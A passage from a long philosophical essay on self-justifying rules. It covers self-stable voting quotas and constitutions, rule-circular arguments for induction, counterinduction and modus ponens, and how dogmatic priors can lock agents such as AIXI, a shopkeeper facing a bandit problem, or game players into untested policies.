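In *Choosing How to Choose: Self-Stable Majority Rules and Constitutions*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) instead let an existing rule stand unless enough people vote to replace it, so it doesn't have to compete with the alternatives on equal terms. Voters also choose the rule before they know which future changes they will support. Each voter has some probability of supporting a change to the status quo, independently of the others, and wants the group's decision to match her own view as often as possible.

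The voting rules compared here are quotas. Under a quota of s, a change passes if at least s voters support it. A quota of s is self-stable if there is no other quota that at least s voters strictly prefer to it.

If all voters are equally likely to support change and their number is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable quota. This is true even if they nearly always want change. Suppose three voters each have a 90% chance of supporting a proposal. Under majority rule, each gets the decision she wants 91% of the time. This would fall to 90.1% if one vote were enough to pass a proposal, and to 82.9% if all three were needed. Whatever the split, each voter is more likely to be on the larger side, so she wants the larger side to win.

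Voters who differ in how likely they are to support change may have no self-stable quota. Barberà and Jackson give an example with five voters, three of whom have a 1/2 chance of supporting change, while the others have chances of 3/8 and 3/16. The first three like a quota of 2 best, the fourth likes 3 and the fifth likes 4. Everyone would raise a quota of 1 or lower a quota of 5. Four voters prefer 3 to 4, so they can lower a quota of 4 to 3. Three voters prefer 2 to 3, so they can then lower it to 2. The other two prefer 3, and under a quota of 2 their two votes are enough to raise it again, so the group could move between 2 and 3 indefinitely.

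Many constitutions avoid this by requiring a larger majority for amendments than for ordinary business. In California, by contrast, school bond measures once needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, voters lowered it to 55%, with 53.4% in favour.

Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule is always self-stable if amending it requires unanimity. Majority rule maximizes voters' total expected utility, so no other quota can make every voter better off. A two-thirds requirement for amendments isn't always enough. If 5 of 16 voters have a 1% chance of supporting change and the other 11 have a 99% chance, those 11, just over two-thirds of the group, would like to reduce the quota from 9 to 6. A unanimity requirement would stop them, so majority rule would survive because of the amendment rule even though it would lose a vote under its own quota.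 Barberà and Jackson set out to predict which constitutions will last, and they state that they are not ranking them by merit.

Barberà and Jackson's result compares simple majority only with other quotas, which treat all voters alike, and so not with dictatorship. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, allows rules that give some voters more power than others, with two modest requirements: additional support never defeats a proposal, and the group follows a unanimous vote either way. Only dictatorships are then sure to survive a vote on changing the rule, provided that there are at least three voters, each is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, and indifferent voters may vote either way on the change.

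To see how majority rule fails here, suppose that Ann and Ben consider a rule that passes a proposal whenever at least one of them supports it. Compared with majority rule, Ann gains when she alone wants a change and loses when Ben alone wants one. These cases are equally likely, so she is indifferent between the two rules, and so is Ben. If both still vote for the new rule, their majority adopts it and Cleo loses her influence. A dictator is never indifferent, because any different rule would sometimes overrule her.

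The result therefore depends on indifferent voters being willing to replace the existing rule. If they always vote to keep it, Gafni finds that only three kinds of rule survive whatever beliefs the voters share about future ballots: dictatorship, majority voting among a fixed group of three with everyone else's vote ignored, and rules under which one voter has a veto and needs the support of one other person from a specified list to pass a proposal. Under the last two kinds, certain pairs of voters get their way whenever they agree. Another rule could help one member of such a pair only when the two disagree, and then at the other's expense, so they never both vote to change the rule.

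## Counterinduction and the self-supporting case for induction

Voters can use their voting rule to choose a voting rule, and so find out whether it would survive. Similarly, a person can use an inductive rule to predict how well that rule will work in future. People who rely on past experience often defend doing so by arguing that it has worked well, so it will go on working well. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume objected that this defence already relies on past experience. Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, compares it to a crystal gazer's defence of his method. When someone questions the method, the gazer looks into his ball and sees that crystal gazing will succeed and science will have a run of bad luck.

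### Assuming a conclusion and using a rule

In the 1950s the philosopher Max Black defended a careful version of the popular answer. Suppose that people have examined many As, in a wide variety of conditions, and most have been B. Black's rule lets them infer that the next A will probably be B. Someone who has met many Italians, most of them dark-eyed, may infer that the next one will have dark eyes. A use of the rule succeeds if it leads from true premises to a true conclusion. Salmon (1957), in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?*, quotes the argument, which runs in short:

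1. Most uses of the rule so far, in a wide variety of conditions, have succeeded.
2. So, probably, the next use will succeed.

The step from 1 to 2 itself uses the rule, with uses of the rule as the As and successes as the Bs.

Black denied that this is circular in the ordinary way. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is already among its premises. For about two thousand years, mathematicians offered premise-circular proofs of Euclid's fifth postulate that assumed something equivalent to it. Black's premise concerns past uses of the rule and his conclusion concerns the next one, so he hasn't assumed what he wants to prove. His argument is rule-circular, meaning that it uses the rule it defends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* credits this distinction to the philosopher Richard Braithwaite.

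A critic also cannot object that the rule is a hidden premise. Every argument uses some rule to get from its premises to its conclusion. If a reasoner had to add that rule to her premises, she would need another rule to get from the longer list to the conclusion, and she would have to add that one too, without end.

Black also argued that the self-supporting argument can give someone more reason to trust the rule. Someone might notice that the rule has succeeded a few times and look for more cases. If the new cases were all failures, she would have less reason to trust the rule, so if they are successes, she must have more.

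Black didn't claim much for the result. Salmon reports that he held that inductive rules can be more or less correct, and that someone who already has some reason to trust a rule might learn from its record that it is better than she thought. In his 1967 encyclopedia entry *Induction*, Black still maintained that nobody had shown such reasoning to be circular, but he admitted that it "does not go to the roots of the philosophical perplexity".

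### The same argument for the opposite rule

Counterinduction is the rule of expecting the opposite of what past experience shows. If most As so far have not been B, it lets a person infer that the next A will probably be B. Having met mostly dark-eyed Italians, she expects the next to have light eyes. Salmon gave it a self-supporting argument of its own:

1. Most uses of counterinduction so far, in a wide variety of conditions, have failed.
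2. So, probably, the next use will succeed.

This step uses counterinduction. The step's premise is true whenever Black's is, at least if people apply both rules to the same yes-or-no questions, because counterinduction then fails exactly when Black's rule succeeds. Salmon concluded that someone who seriously wanted to know which rule predicts better could not find out from either argument.

He argued that the circularity lies in the word "support". A person who treats past successes as evidence of future success has already assumed that Black's rule is correct. She could instead treat the same successes as evidence that the rule will start to fail, or as no evidence either way, and only her choice of inductive rule determines which.

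Black published a reply in 1958. Peter Achinstein thought neither Salmon's argument nor Black's reply was sufficient, and made his own attempt to show that Black's argument is circular. Black answered him, and Achinstein responded in 1963. Salmon later thought that his main point still held, because counterinduction has exactly the same relation to its self-supporting argument as Black's rule has to his.

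Black held that nobody may use a self-supporting argument for a rule she has independent reason to reject, which would exclude counterinduction. Salmon agreed that counterinduction has independent faults, but asked what we should say if nobody had noticed them. The argument for it would then look as good as Black's does now, and Black's rule might have faults that most people haven't noticed yet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends a similar restriction, on which a way of reasoning is innocent until proven guilty. Its main reason for rejecting counterinduction is that it has typically led to false conclusions. Inductivists will accept this reason, but counterinductivists will count it in favour of their rule.

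In his textbook *Choice and Chance* (1966), Brian Skyrms considered a way to avoid using any rule in its own defence. He sorted inductive arguments into levels. Arguments on the first level are about ordinary things such as the weather, arguments on the second are about arguments on the first, and so on. Each level has its own rule, supported by an argument on the next level, so no argument uses the rule it defends. But a counterinductivist can build the same structure. Her weather forecasts have mostly been wrong, so on the second level she infers that the next one will be right. Her second-level inferences have mostly been wrong too, so on the third level she infers that this one is right.

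### Ninety successes in a hundred

The parallel isn't perfect, and some numbers show where it fails. Salmon also states both rules for frequencies. If m of n observed As have been B, induction estimates the long-run frequency of B at m/n, and counterinduction estimates it at (n − m)/n.

Suppose a person has applied both rules to 100 yes-or-no questions about the weather. Induction was right about 90 of them and counterinduction about the other 10. An inductivist estimates from this record that induction will be right 90% of the time in future and counterinduction 10%. A counterinductivist estimates that counterinduction will be right 90% of the time, since (100 − 10)/100 is 90%, and induction 10%. The table also gives the estimates for the opposite record.

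| Past record | Estimator | Induction's future success | Counterinduction's future success | Rule that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction 90, counterinduction 10 | inductivist | 90% | 10% | induction |
| Induction 90, counterinduction 10 | counterinductivist | 10% | 90% | counterinduction |
| Induction 10, counterinduction 90 | inductivist | 10% | 90% | counterinduction |
| Induction 10, counterinduction 90 | counterinductivist | 90% | 10% | induction |

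Both rules are self-recommending on the first record, but on the second they are self-undermining, since each recommends the other. Anyone who followed the recommendations on the second record would keep switching between the two rules for as long as the record favoured counterinduction.

Counterinduction could have a perfect record. Suppose that dry and wet days alternate, beginning with a dry one. After any odd number of days, most days so far have been dry, and the next is wet. Black's rule therefore gives the wrong forecast each time, and counterinduction gives the right one. After an even number of days there is a tie, and neither rule gives a forecast. Because counterinduction has succeeded so often, anyone who uses it to judge itself must expect it to fail tomorrow.

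So counterinduction endorses itself only while it is failing, whereas induction endorses itself while it is succeeding. A bad record counts against a rule's future only if the past is a guide to the future, so an inductivist who rejects counterinduction because it needs a bad record to look good is assuming something a counterinductivist denies. She complains in turn that inductivists grow more confident in their rule the longer its lucky run lasts. A third party would have to decide whether a good record is a good sign before preferring the inductivist's pattern to hers.

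Black's observation that the record could have gone against his rule doesn't distinguish the two arguments either, because both could have failed. An inductivist would have had to condemn induction if it had succeeded 10 times in 100, and a counterinductivist would have had to condemn counterinduction if it had succeeded 90 times in 100.

The asymmetry does establish, without help from either rule, that anyone who defends counterinduction by its own standard must admit that most of its forecasts so far have been wrong. A defender who bet on those forecasts must also accept that she has probably lost money, but she can still dispute whether she should expect to lose the next bet.

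### Three colours in an urn

Salmon also objected to counterinduction for a reason unrelated to its record. In 1957 he noted that the rule, as Black had stated it, leads to contradiction. Suppose someone draws 60 balls from an urn, putting each one back, and gets 30 red, 20 yellow and 10 blue. The observed frequencies are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the expected frequency of each colour is 1 minus its observed frequency, she should expect red 1/2 of the time, yellow 2/3 and blue 5/6. These add up to 2, but if every ball is exactly one of these colours, the frequencies must add up to 1.

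With k colours the total is always k − 1, because the k observed frequencies add up to 1 and the rule subtracts each of them from 1. The total is therefore correct only when there are two colours. If she treated her three expectations as fair prices for three tickets, each paying £1 if its colour came up, she would pay £2 for the set. Exactly one ticket would win, so she would lose £1 whatever colour came up, which means that refusing the tickets dominates buying them.

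This is a real fault, and nobody needs to trust track records to see it. But a counterinductivist can easily repair it by dividing each figure by k − 1. Her expectations become 1/4 for red, 1/3 for yellow and 5/12 for blue. They add up to 1, and she still expects the rarest colour most often. Salmon allowed that consistent rules of this general kind exist, and he had one in mind when he went on to discuss counterinduction.

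Salmon (1963), in *On Vindicating Induction*, therefore added a second requirement, linguistic invariance, under which an estimate must not change merely because someone describes the same facts in different words. The repaired rule violates this requirement. If we group yellow and blue as "not red", only two possibilities remain, each with an observed frequency of 1/2, and the rule's estimate for red rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Induction gives 1/2 for red on either description.

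Together, the two requirements are very strong. Let f(x) be the estimate for an outcome with observed frequency x, and suppose that this estimate depends only on x.

1. For three outcomes with observed frequencies x, y and 1 − x − y, the estimates must add up to 1: f(x) + f(y) + f(1 − x − y) = 1.
2. If someone describes the first two as a single outcome, then f(x + y) + f(1 − x − y) = 1.
3. Hence f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

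An outcome that includes every possibility has a frequency of 1 and must get an estimate of 1. If it is divided into n equally frequent parts, each part gets an estimate of 1/n, so m of those parts together get m/n. So f(m/n) = m/n, which is induction in Salmon's sense. No other rule satisfies both requirements.

Requiring invariance excludes much more than counterinduction. The cautious doctor's rule starts from even odds and moves halfway towards the observed frequency. If red has come up half the time and she started from 1/3 for each of three colours, she would expect red 5/12 of the time, but if she started from 1/2 for red and 1/2 for not red, she would stay at 1/2. Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event a probability of (N + 1)/(N + M + 2) after N occurrences and M failures to occur, has the same problem. Few people would put these rules in the same class as counterinduction.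 Their defenders can reply that an estimate should depend on which possibilities a person distinguishes at the start, but that means rejecting invariance, and a counterinductivist can reject it too.

Induction can also give contradictory estimates, depending on the words it is applied to. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green up to a certain time and blue afterwards. Before that time, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. Someone who applies induction to both words should expect all later emeralds to be green and all of them to be blue, and those two estimates also add up to 2. Salmon responded by restricting the words to which his rule applies.

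The coherence objection doesn't apply to the self-supporting argument for counterinduction, because that argument concerns only success and failure, and estimates of 90% and 10% add up to 1. An opponent who uses the objection to reject the rule is judging it by a separate standard, rather than by what it implies about itself.

### Deductive rules that prove themselves

Rule-circular arguments are just as easy to construct for deductive rules, which are supposed to always lead from true premises to true conclusions. Modus ponens lets us infer Q from "if P then Q" and P. Salmon defends it with a deliberately useless argument that uses modus ponens itself: if snow is white, then modus ponens is valid; snow is white; so modus ponens is valid. He then does the same for the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which goes from "if P then Q" and Q to P: if affirming the consequent is valid, then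 coal is black; coal is black; so affirming the consequent is valid.

Susan Haack gave a subtler pair of arguments in *The Justification of Deduction* (1976), where she called affirming the consequent "modus morons". A logician might defend modus ponens with the truth table for "if", on which "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Suppose that "A" and "if A then B" are both true. By the truth table, if both are true, then "B" is true. So "B" is true. The last step uses modus ponens, but the argument at least appeals to the meaning of "if".

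Modus morons has a defence of the same sort. Suppose that "if A then B" and "B" are both true. The defender needs to conclude that "A" is true.

1. If "if A then B" is true, then "B" is true. (This holds because "B" is true.)
2. If "A" is true, then if "if A then B" is true, "B" is true. (This follows from the truth table.)
3. So "A" is true.

According to line 2, if "A" is true then line 1 holds. Line 1 does hold, so modus morons allows the defender to infer that "A" is true. Both premises are correct, and she has used only the rule she set out to defend.

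An example refutes modus morons. If Rome is in France, then Rome is in Europe, and Rome is in Europe, but it doesn't follow that Rome is in France. Huber generalizes from such tests in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*. In every case that people have been able to check, the rules of classical logic have never led from truth to falsehood, and every tested rule that goes beyond classical logic has a counterexample. He infers by induction that all and only the classical rules preserve truth. Haack had objected that inductive support for deduction would be too weak, because it would show only that deduction usually works. Huber replies that his argument concludes that deduction always works, though he grants that he hasn't shown that it must.

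Huber's argument distinguishes modus ponens from modus morons by examining cases rather than relying on self-support. It also needs induction to generalize from the cases people have checked to the rest. A counterinductivist would take the past success of modus ponens as a reason to expect it to fail. Huber defends induction separately, with a deductive proof that it achieves a particular aim.

Arthur Prior's *The Runabout Inference-Ticket* (1960) introduced a connective, "tonk", whose rules are worse than modus morons. From P, a person may infer "P tonk Q", and from "P tonk Q", she may infer Q. Together, the rules let her infer any statement from any other, including a defence of the rules themselves. From "Snow is white", she can infer "Snow is white tonk the rules for tonk are valid", and from that, "The rules for tonk are valid". She can prove in the same way that they are invalid.

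### Rules that are in fact reliable

Defenders of rule-circular arguments have tried to distinguish the good ones from the bad. In *Reliability, Justification, and the Problem of Induction* (1984), James Van Cleve distinguishes them by whether the rule is reliable. An inductive argument for induction can justify its conclusion if induction does mostly lead from true premises to true conclusions, even if the person giving the argument hasn't first shown that it does. Modus morons and tonk are unreliable, so no argument that uses them justifies anything. If the world is as most people take it to be, the same is true of counterinduction.

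This uses the asymmetry between the two records better than the original argument did. A reliable rule will usually have a good record. A good record for induction would make Black's premise true, but a good record for counterinduction would make the premise of its self-supporting argument false, because that premise is that counterinduction has mostly failed. So the counterinductive argument can meet Van Cleve's condition and have a true premise only if counterinduction is reliable even though it has mostly failed so far.

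A counterinductivist can accept all of that. She believes that her rule has had a bad start and will do well from now on, and if she is right about the long run, her argument meets Van Cleve's condition. He says what must be true for a person to be justified. To find out whether it is true of her, she would have to learn which rule is reliable, and she can investigate that only with the rules she already uses. His account may well be correct about justification, since people do seem to know things without being able to defend their methods. But on his account, the justification comes entirely from the rule's reliability, not from its support for itself, which counterinduction also has when its record is bad.

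### Rules that belong to a concept

Paul Boghossian, in *Knowledge of Logic* (2000), restricts rule-circular arguments to rules that help constitute the meaning of a concept. If someone accepts "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "it is raining", but sees no reason to infer that the street is wet, she arguably doesn't understand "if". Modus ponens therefore qualifies, but modus morons doesn't, because people can understand "if" without using it.

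Tonk looks like a harder case because its two rules are all there is to its meaning, but no meaning fits both rules. Suppose that P is true and Q is false. "P tonk Q" must be true by the first rule, since it follows from P, and false by the second, since Q follows from it. Boghossian can therefore say that the rules do not constitute a concept.

Some bad rules do seem to constitute a concept. Suppose the word "glem" has two rules: anyone born on a Tuesday is a glem, and any glem is dishonest. The word could have a definite meaning, such as "dishonest or born on a Tuesday", but the second rule would then lead to false accusations. Michael Dummett made a similar point with a real ethnic insult. Boghossian's later work excludes defective concepts, which seems right. But people who use "glem" will not discover the defect by following its rules, so they need some other way to tell good concepts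 from bad ones.

It is also unclear which concept induction would belong to. A counterinductivist appears to understand "Italian", "most" and "next" as well as anyone. The philosopher P. F. Strawson proposed in 1952 that induction belongs to the concept of being reasonable, since having reasonable beliefs about unobserved things just means having beliefs with good inductive support. Salmon answered that "reasonable" can mean either "in keeping with accepted rules" or "well suited to one's ends". Induction is reasonable in the first sense, but the question at issue is whether it suits the aim of having true beliefs. Salmon complained that, on Strawson's view, using induction only entitles people to call themselves reasonable.

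Black came to hold a view much like Strawson's. He thought of induction as an institution, comparable to the law, in which every sane adult takes part. Its rules give phrases such as "good reason" their meaning. He also fairly stated the main objection to this view, which is that an eccentric philosopher might misuse the phrase "good reason" and then prove by his own criteria that he had good reasons for using it as he did. Black replied that questioning the whole institution at once is nonsense, because the questioner has to use words that depend on it.

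Even if that is so, it protects only what all users of the words have in common. Both ways of deriving a credence from the doctor's records belong to the institution, yet they lead to different choices of medicine. Black accepted that the problem of comparing inductive rules remains.

### Rules that people cannot do without

David Enoch and Joshua Schechter, in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?* (2008), drop the appeal to meaning. On their account, a person may rely on a basic method if it is indispensable to a project that reason requires her to pursue, such as explaining the world. She must be able to succeed at the project by using the method, and success must be impossible if the method doesn't work. The idea comes from Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which holds that induction will work if any method will.

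Counterinduction appears to fail this test. In a region where nine days in ten are dry, counterinduction works very badly, yet people can still predict the weather, so successful prediction doesn't depend on it. Tonk appears to fail too, because nobody could explain anything with rules that prove every statement.

But Black's rule never forecasts the alternating weather correctly, and people can still predict that weather perfectly by noticing that dry and wet days take turns. So Black's rule isn't indispensable either. A defender could plausibly say that noticing the pattern is also a kind of induction, and that people need induction in this broad sense. But induction in this sense isn't a definite rule. It covers Black's rule, Laplace's, the rule of expecting any pattern to continue, and many others that conflict, so the fact that people need it doesn't single out any one of these rules.

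The account also depends on which projects people must pursue. Most people would agree that trying to understand the world is one. Someone whose only aim was to form beliefs that counterinduction supports could not succeed without counterinduction, but Enoch and Schechter exclude her because reason doesn't require anyone to have that aim. This judgement about aims seems sound, but she can't derive it from any inductive rule's support for itself.

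### Facts in place of rules

The replies so far all try to pick out the right rules. Norton (2013), in *A Material Dissolution of the Problem of Induction*, argues that there are no universal inductive rules, and that facts about a particular subject make an inductive inference about it good. A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C may infer that all samples do, because samples of one element generally agree in such properties. Some elements come in several forms with different melting points, and the chemist takes the risk that bismuth is one of them.

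On this view, Salmon's parallel can't be set up, because neither "Most As have been B, so the next will be B" nor the opposite inference is good or bad until someone says what the As are. Sometimes a counterinductive forecast is the right one. If 20 of the first 25 cards from an ordinary shuffled pack are red, the next is probably black, because 21 of the 27 cards left are black. A player who expects black is relying on her knowledge of the pack, not on counterinduction as a general rule.

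This raises the question of how anyone knows the facts that justify the inferences. Chemists know that elements are generally uniform from other facts about atoms, but they learned those facts through other inductive inferences, which depended on further facts. The philosopher Elliott Sober, who holds a similar view of induction, still concludes that Hume was right: present observations support predictions only with further assumptions, and the need for assumptions never goes away. Samir Okasha objects to Norton's earlier suggestion that some chains of justification might end in brute facts of experience. If those facts can support an inference on their own, he argues, it is unclear why every other inference needs a further fact.

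Norton now answers that both critics picture knowledge as a tower, with bare observations at the bottom and each layer resting only on those below. In mature science, he says, support runs in many directions. Scientists may provisionally adopt a hypothesis, use it to justify an inference, and later find evidence for the hypothesis itself. When they do this thoroughly, they end up with a body of facts that support one another. He points out that someone who doubts evolution will eventually have to doubt geology, the dating of rocks and much of physics as well.

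This describes how scientists argue better than anything in Black's rule does, and it explains why nobody practises counterinduction. A counterinductivist would need a fact to justify each reversal, as the card player does, and would rarely find one. But Norton calls the whole structure "self-supporting", which invites the old comparison with counterinduction again, this time between whole bodies of belief. A second body of beliefs could agree with science about everything up to this moment but hold that bismuth, atoms and rocks will all behave differently from now on. Its claims could support one another just as closely, and every observation so far would fit it equally well. Norton can say that no scientist has any reason to believe in such a change, but the facts a scientist would cite are about atoms and elements in general, including future ones, and the second body of beliefs replaces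 every one of those facts.

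## Dogmatic priors and policies that never test themselves

Two people who agree about everything observed so far may still act differently because they expect different things to happen next. Expected-utility maximisation doesn't settle which of them is right. The proof that this rule strictly recommends itself assumes nothing about an agent's credences except that they obey the laws of probability. Each person can therefore use the proof to conclude that she should keep maximising with her current credences.

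A simpler version of Verity's ticket shows what this allows. The ticket pays 1 if some event occurs, and every price from 0 to 1 is equally likely. By the same calculation as before, someone with a credence of p who leaves the decision to a person with a credence of q expects a gain per offer of

pq − q²/2.

This is greatest when q = p. The table applies the formula to three people.

| Credence of the person who decides | Expected gain at credence 0.9 | Expected gain at credence 0.1 | Expected gain at credence 0.5 |
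|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.405 | −0.315 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | −0.075 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.005 | 0.045 |

Each person ranks herself first. Suppose the event actually occurs half the time, so the last column gives the real averages. The people at 0.9 and 0.1 each earn 0.045 per offer, while the person at 0.5 earns 0.125.

If all three see the result of every event, and none of them is certain of the frequency, their credences will move towards 0.5. But suppose the price is always 0.3 and only buyers find out whether a ticket would have won. The person with credence 0.9 buys every ticket, wins half the time and soon notices her mistake. The person with credence 0.1 buys none. Unless she is willing to buy a ticket just to learn the result, she will keep missing an average gain of 0.2 per offer and never see evidence of it.

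### A threat that nobody tests

An agent may also have reasons never to give up reward for the information. Suppose she earns a reward of 0.5 at each step while she obeys some instruction. She has a credence of 0.99 that if she ever deviates, she will earn 0 forever, and a credence of 0.01 that she will earn 1 forever. Her expected reward per step is 0.01 if she deviates and 0.5 if she obeys, so she obeys.

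Both of her hypotheses imply that obeying earns 0.5, so earning 0.5 is not evidence for one over the other. After a million steps her credences are still 0.99 and 0.01. If deviating actually earns 1 forever, she has given up half a million and will give up more, even though every prediction she has made about her own earnings has come true.

She can't make a brief trial, because she believes that the first deviation determines everything that follows. Suppose she could go back to obeying after a bad result. With N steps left, one trial followed by the better option has an expected reward of 0.01N + 0.99 × 0.5(N − 1), compared with 0.5N for obeying throughout, so the trial is worth making if N is more than 99. A patient agent with the same credences about what deviating earns would test them if and only if she could undo the test.

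Her obedience may also be wise. If deviating really does earn 0 forever, no one could do better than she does, and her record would look the same as it would if deviating earned more.

### AIXI and the choice of a machine

The agent considers only two hypotheses, which one might blame for the problem. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. At each step it takes an action, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and updates its credences. It chooses actions to maximise expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. No computer could run AIXI, because no general method can finish the calculation, but researchers have used it as a standard for perfect learning and planning.

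AIXI starts with a prior that gives more credence to simpler environments. If the shortest program that simulates an environment is K bits long, that environment gets a weight of 2^−K, so a 10-bit environment gets about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so AIXI's prior depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, which is a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. Choosing one is much like choosing a programming language.

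The choice of machine matters little for pure prediction. Ray Solomonoff's method of induction uses the same kind of prior to predict a sequence of digits, and changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no comparable guarantee, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes, while a predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicted.

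Their main construction is a dogmatic prior. It starts with any ordinary universal prior, any small number ε above 0, and any policy that a program could carry out. A policy is a plan that gives an action for every possible history.

1. Define a special environment. It behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy, and it pays 0 for ever after the first deviation.
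2. Give this environment a weight of 1/2, and multiply all the ordinary weights by ε/2. Every environment still has a positive weight, so the result is another universal prior.
3. While the agent follows the policy, the special environment and the ordinary prior make the same predictions. Their shares of the agent's credence therefore stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).
4. Deviating earns nothing in the special environment and at most 1 a step anywhere else, so its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
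5. Whenever the ordinary prior gives the policy an expected reward above ε, following the policy is the only optimal action.

If ε is 0.02, for example, AIXI assigns the threatened punishment a credence of about 0.98 and expects a reward of at most 0.0196 from deviating. It will follow the policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above 0.02. Below that, it may deviate, since it has little reward left to lose.

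The policy can be very poor. Leike and Hutter describe a task that gives a reward of 1 for each digit predicted correctly, and a policy that gets every third digit right. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI averages 1/3 per digit, while random guessing would average 1/2. The threat works only on an agent that gives weight to future rewards, so if AIXI considered only its next reward, it would learn to predict the digits properly.

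*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also contains a version of the theorem. In it, every environment has a twin that behaves the same way as long as the agent follows the chosen policy but punishes any deviation, and the prior gives much more weight to the twins. This version does not require the ordinary prior's overall prediction to count as an environment.

One could object that no sensible person would choose a machine that builds in such a threat. Leike and Hutter agree that the machine is unnatural, but it is hard to say why. One proposal is to accept a machine only if it can run a standard machine's programs with a short translator, and the standard machine can run its programs with a short translator too. The dogmatic machine needs only about −log₂ ε extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, or 6 bits when ε is 0.02. Translating in the other direction takes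 more bits because the translator must include the policy, but a policy such as doing nothing is easy to describe. The proposal also leaves open which machine should be the standard. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 by working out how often machines would simulate one another in the long run, but the distribution he needed doesn't exist.

Another of Leike and Hutter's priors makes AIXI resemble the permissive rule. Suppose AIXI counts rewards over only three steps and has two possible actions at each. The machine reads three random binary digits, which determine which of AIXI's three actions it swaps for the other option. All eight strings of digits are equally likely, so whatever AIXI does, the environment receives each of the eight possible sequences of actions with probability 1/8. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI may follow any of them.

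### Every policy is Pareto optimal

AIXI maximises expected reward under its own prior, so it recommends itself whichever machine supplies that prior. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the measure and the agent use the same machine. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another machine. They also prove that every computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine's measure.

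One of their constructions uses an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent starts with one particular action, and 0 forever if it starts with any other. The prior assigns this environment a weight of 0.999. Every policy that starts with the favoured action then scores above 0.999, and every other policy scores below 0.001.

Hutter had also shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, whichever machine it uses. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, with dominance defined over environments instead of states of the world. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal if the environments include all the computable ones, so Pareto optimality doesn't resolve the difficulty, even though its definition doesn't involve weights.

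No policy dominates another. To dominate a policy A, a policy B would have to do better than A in some environment, so there would be a first history after which they take different actions. But A does better than B in an environment that produces exactly that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is A's and 0 forever if it isn't. A program can simulate this environment even if no program could carry out A, because the program only has to contain one finite history and one action.

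Dominance ruled out refusing treatment in the choice between medicines, but it rules out no policy here, because for any action there is an environment that rewards it. Even the agent that seeks the lowest expected reward is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter point out that the environments in the proof are quite simple, so someone who considered a much smaller class could face the same problem. She can't rank policies without the weights in her prior.

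### A shopkeeper who gives up too soon

Agents can settle on a poor policy even without a threat. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly between several options with unknown average payoffs, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. According to Leike and Hutter, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any machine that pays something. The economist Michael Rothschild had found a milder form of this problem in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), where a shop must learn which of two prices is more profitable. A shopkeeper who maximises expected discounted profit may settle for ever on the worse price, even though her prior is not dogmatic.

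In a simple version, the low price is known to earn 0.45 per customer. The high price earns 1 from each customer who buys, and the shopkeeper thinks the chance of a purchase at that price is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. Each customer's profit counts 0.9 times as much as the previous customer's. She begins with the high price, which she expects to earn 0.5. Each refusal divides the odds that the chance is 0.8 by four, and each purchase multiplies them by four.

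Her best policy is to charge the high price until refusals outnumber purchases by two. Her credence that the chance is 0.8 is then 1/17, so another trial would earn 0.24 on average, 0.21 less than the low price. Even if one more customer could reveal the true chance, the expected benefit from all later sales would be only 1/17 × 0.35 × 9, or about 0.19. She therefore switches to the low price and learns nothing more about the high one.

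If the chance of a purchase really is 0.8, refusals will at some point outnumber purchases by two with probability (0.2/0.8)², or 1/16. The shopkeeper can work this out before she opens. Her credence that she will abandon the right price and end up with the wrong one is 1/32. She accepts that risk because further trials would cost more than she expects to gain from them.

A mistaken belief can also persist when an agent deals with other people. In a self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined in 1993, each player does what is best given her beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens, but they may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. A Nash equilibrium, the more familiar notion from game theory, requires each player's strategy to be best against what the others really would do.

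Suppose two partners, Ann and Ben, each earn 1 a year from a business. If either asks to dissolve it, an arbitrator will award its whole value, worth 3 a year, to one of them. Ann thinks the arbitrator would favour Ben, and Ben thinks the arbitrator would favour Ann, so neither asks. They can't both be right. If the arbitrator would choose Ann with probability r, regardless of who asked, dissolving the business would be worth an average of 3r a year to Ann and 3(1 − r) to Ben, so at least one of them would average 1.5 or more. But as long as they stay in business, both see exactly what they expect every year.

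### Forecasters who expect to be right

An agent's credences also imply an opinion of her own forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, events she gives a probability of 30% occur 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. She is coherent if her credences obey the laws of probability and she updates them in the standard way. Dawid proves in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who learns each result before making the next forecast will be certain that she is calibrated.

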